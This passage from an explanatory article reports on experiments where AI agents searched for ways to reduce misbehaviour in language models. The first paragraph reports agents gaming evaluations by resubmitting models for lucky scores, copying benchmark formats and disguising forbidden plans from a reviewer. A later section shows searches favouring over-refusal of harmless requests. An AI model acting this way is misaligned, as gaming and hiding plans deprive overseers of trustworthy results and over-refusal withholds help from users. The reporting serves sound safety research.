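The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent submitted the same model again, hoping noise would produce a higher score. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some methods did more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

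The true number could be higher because the agents and the reviewer were the same model and might share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because Claude Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to show up in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Refusal as a cheap way to look safe

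A model can also lower its rate of misbehaviour by doing less. Extra results in the blog version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, show how strongly the search tended toward this. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, using Petri to score the results. The researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original.

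The best accepted version scored 21.6, and the highest-scoring rejected version scored 48.0. The rejected version did better on nine of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, but it also refused more harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the test for refusing harmless requests. In a second run with a 72-billion-parameter model, all 12 rejected versions that outscored the winner also failed it. Without the test, the search would have chosen a model that looked much safer partly because it was less willing to help.

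In a self-judging loop, a model may give reckless advice less often because it refuses more requests, not because its judgment has improved. Measuring its answers to harmless requests in every round would help distinguish these explanations.

The safeguards against other side effects were looser. A method passed the capability check unless scores fell by roughly 11 to 13 points, about the smallest drop the test could distinguish from noise. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

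### Training a stronger successor

In the experiment closest to an AI shaping its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

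The successor was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 against 156 on a general index of ability. The 65% figure is weaker evidence than the results on unseen benchmarks, because the agent was improving its results on the same Petri audit that produced it.

In these experiments, correction came from people choosing tests and agents searching for methods that passed them. Neither the agents nor the target models had to notice a flaw in their own values. Every attempt started from the same target model, so the experiments don't show whether a corrected value would last through repeated rounds.

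The approach works best where someone can already measure the failure. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in other cases, a safety assessment could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established benchmarks partly to avoid this danger. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that made the models in Shao and colleagues' study less safe.
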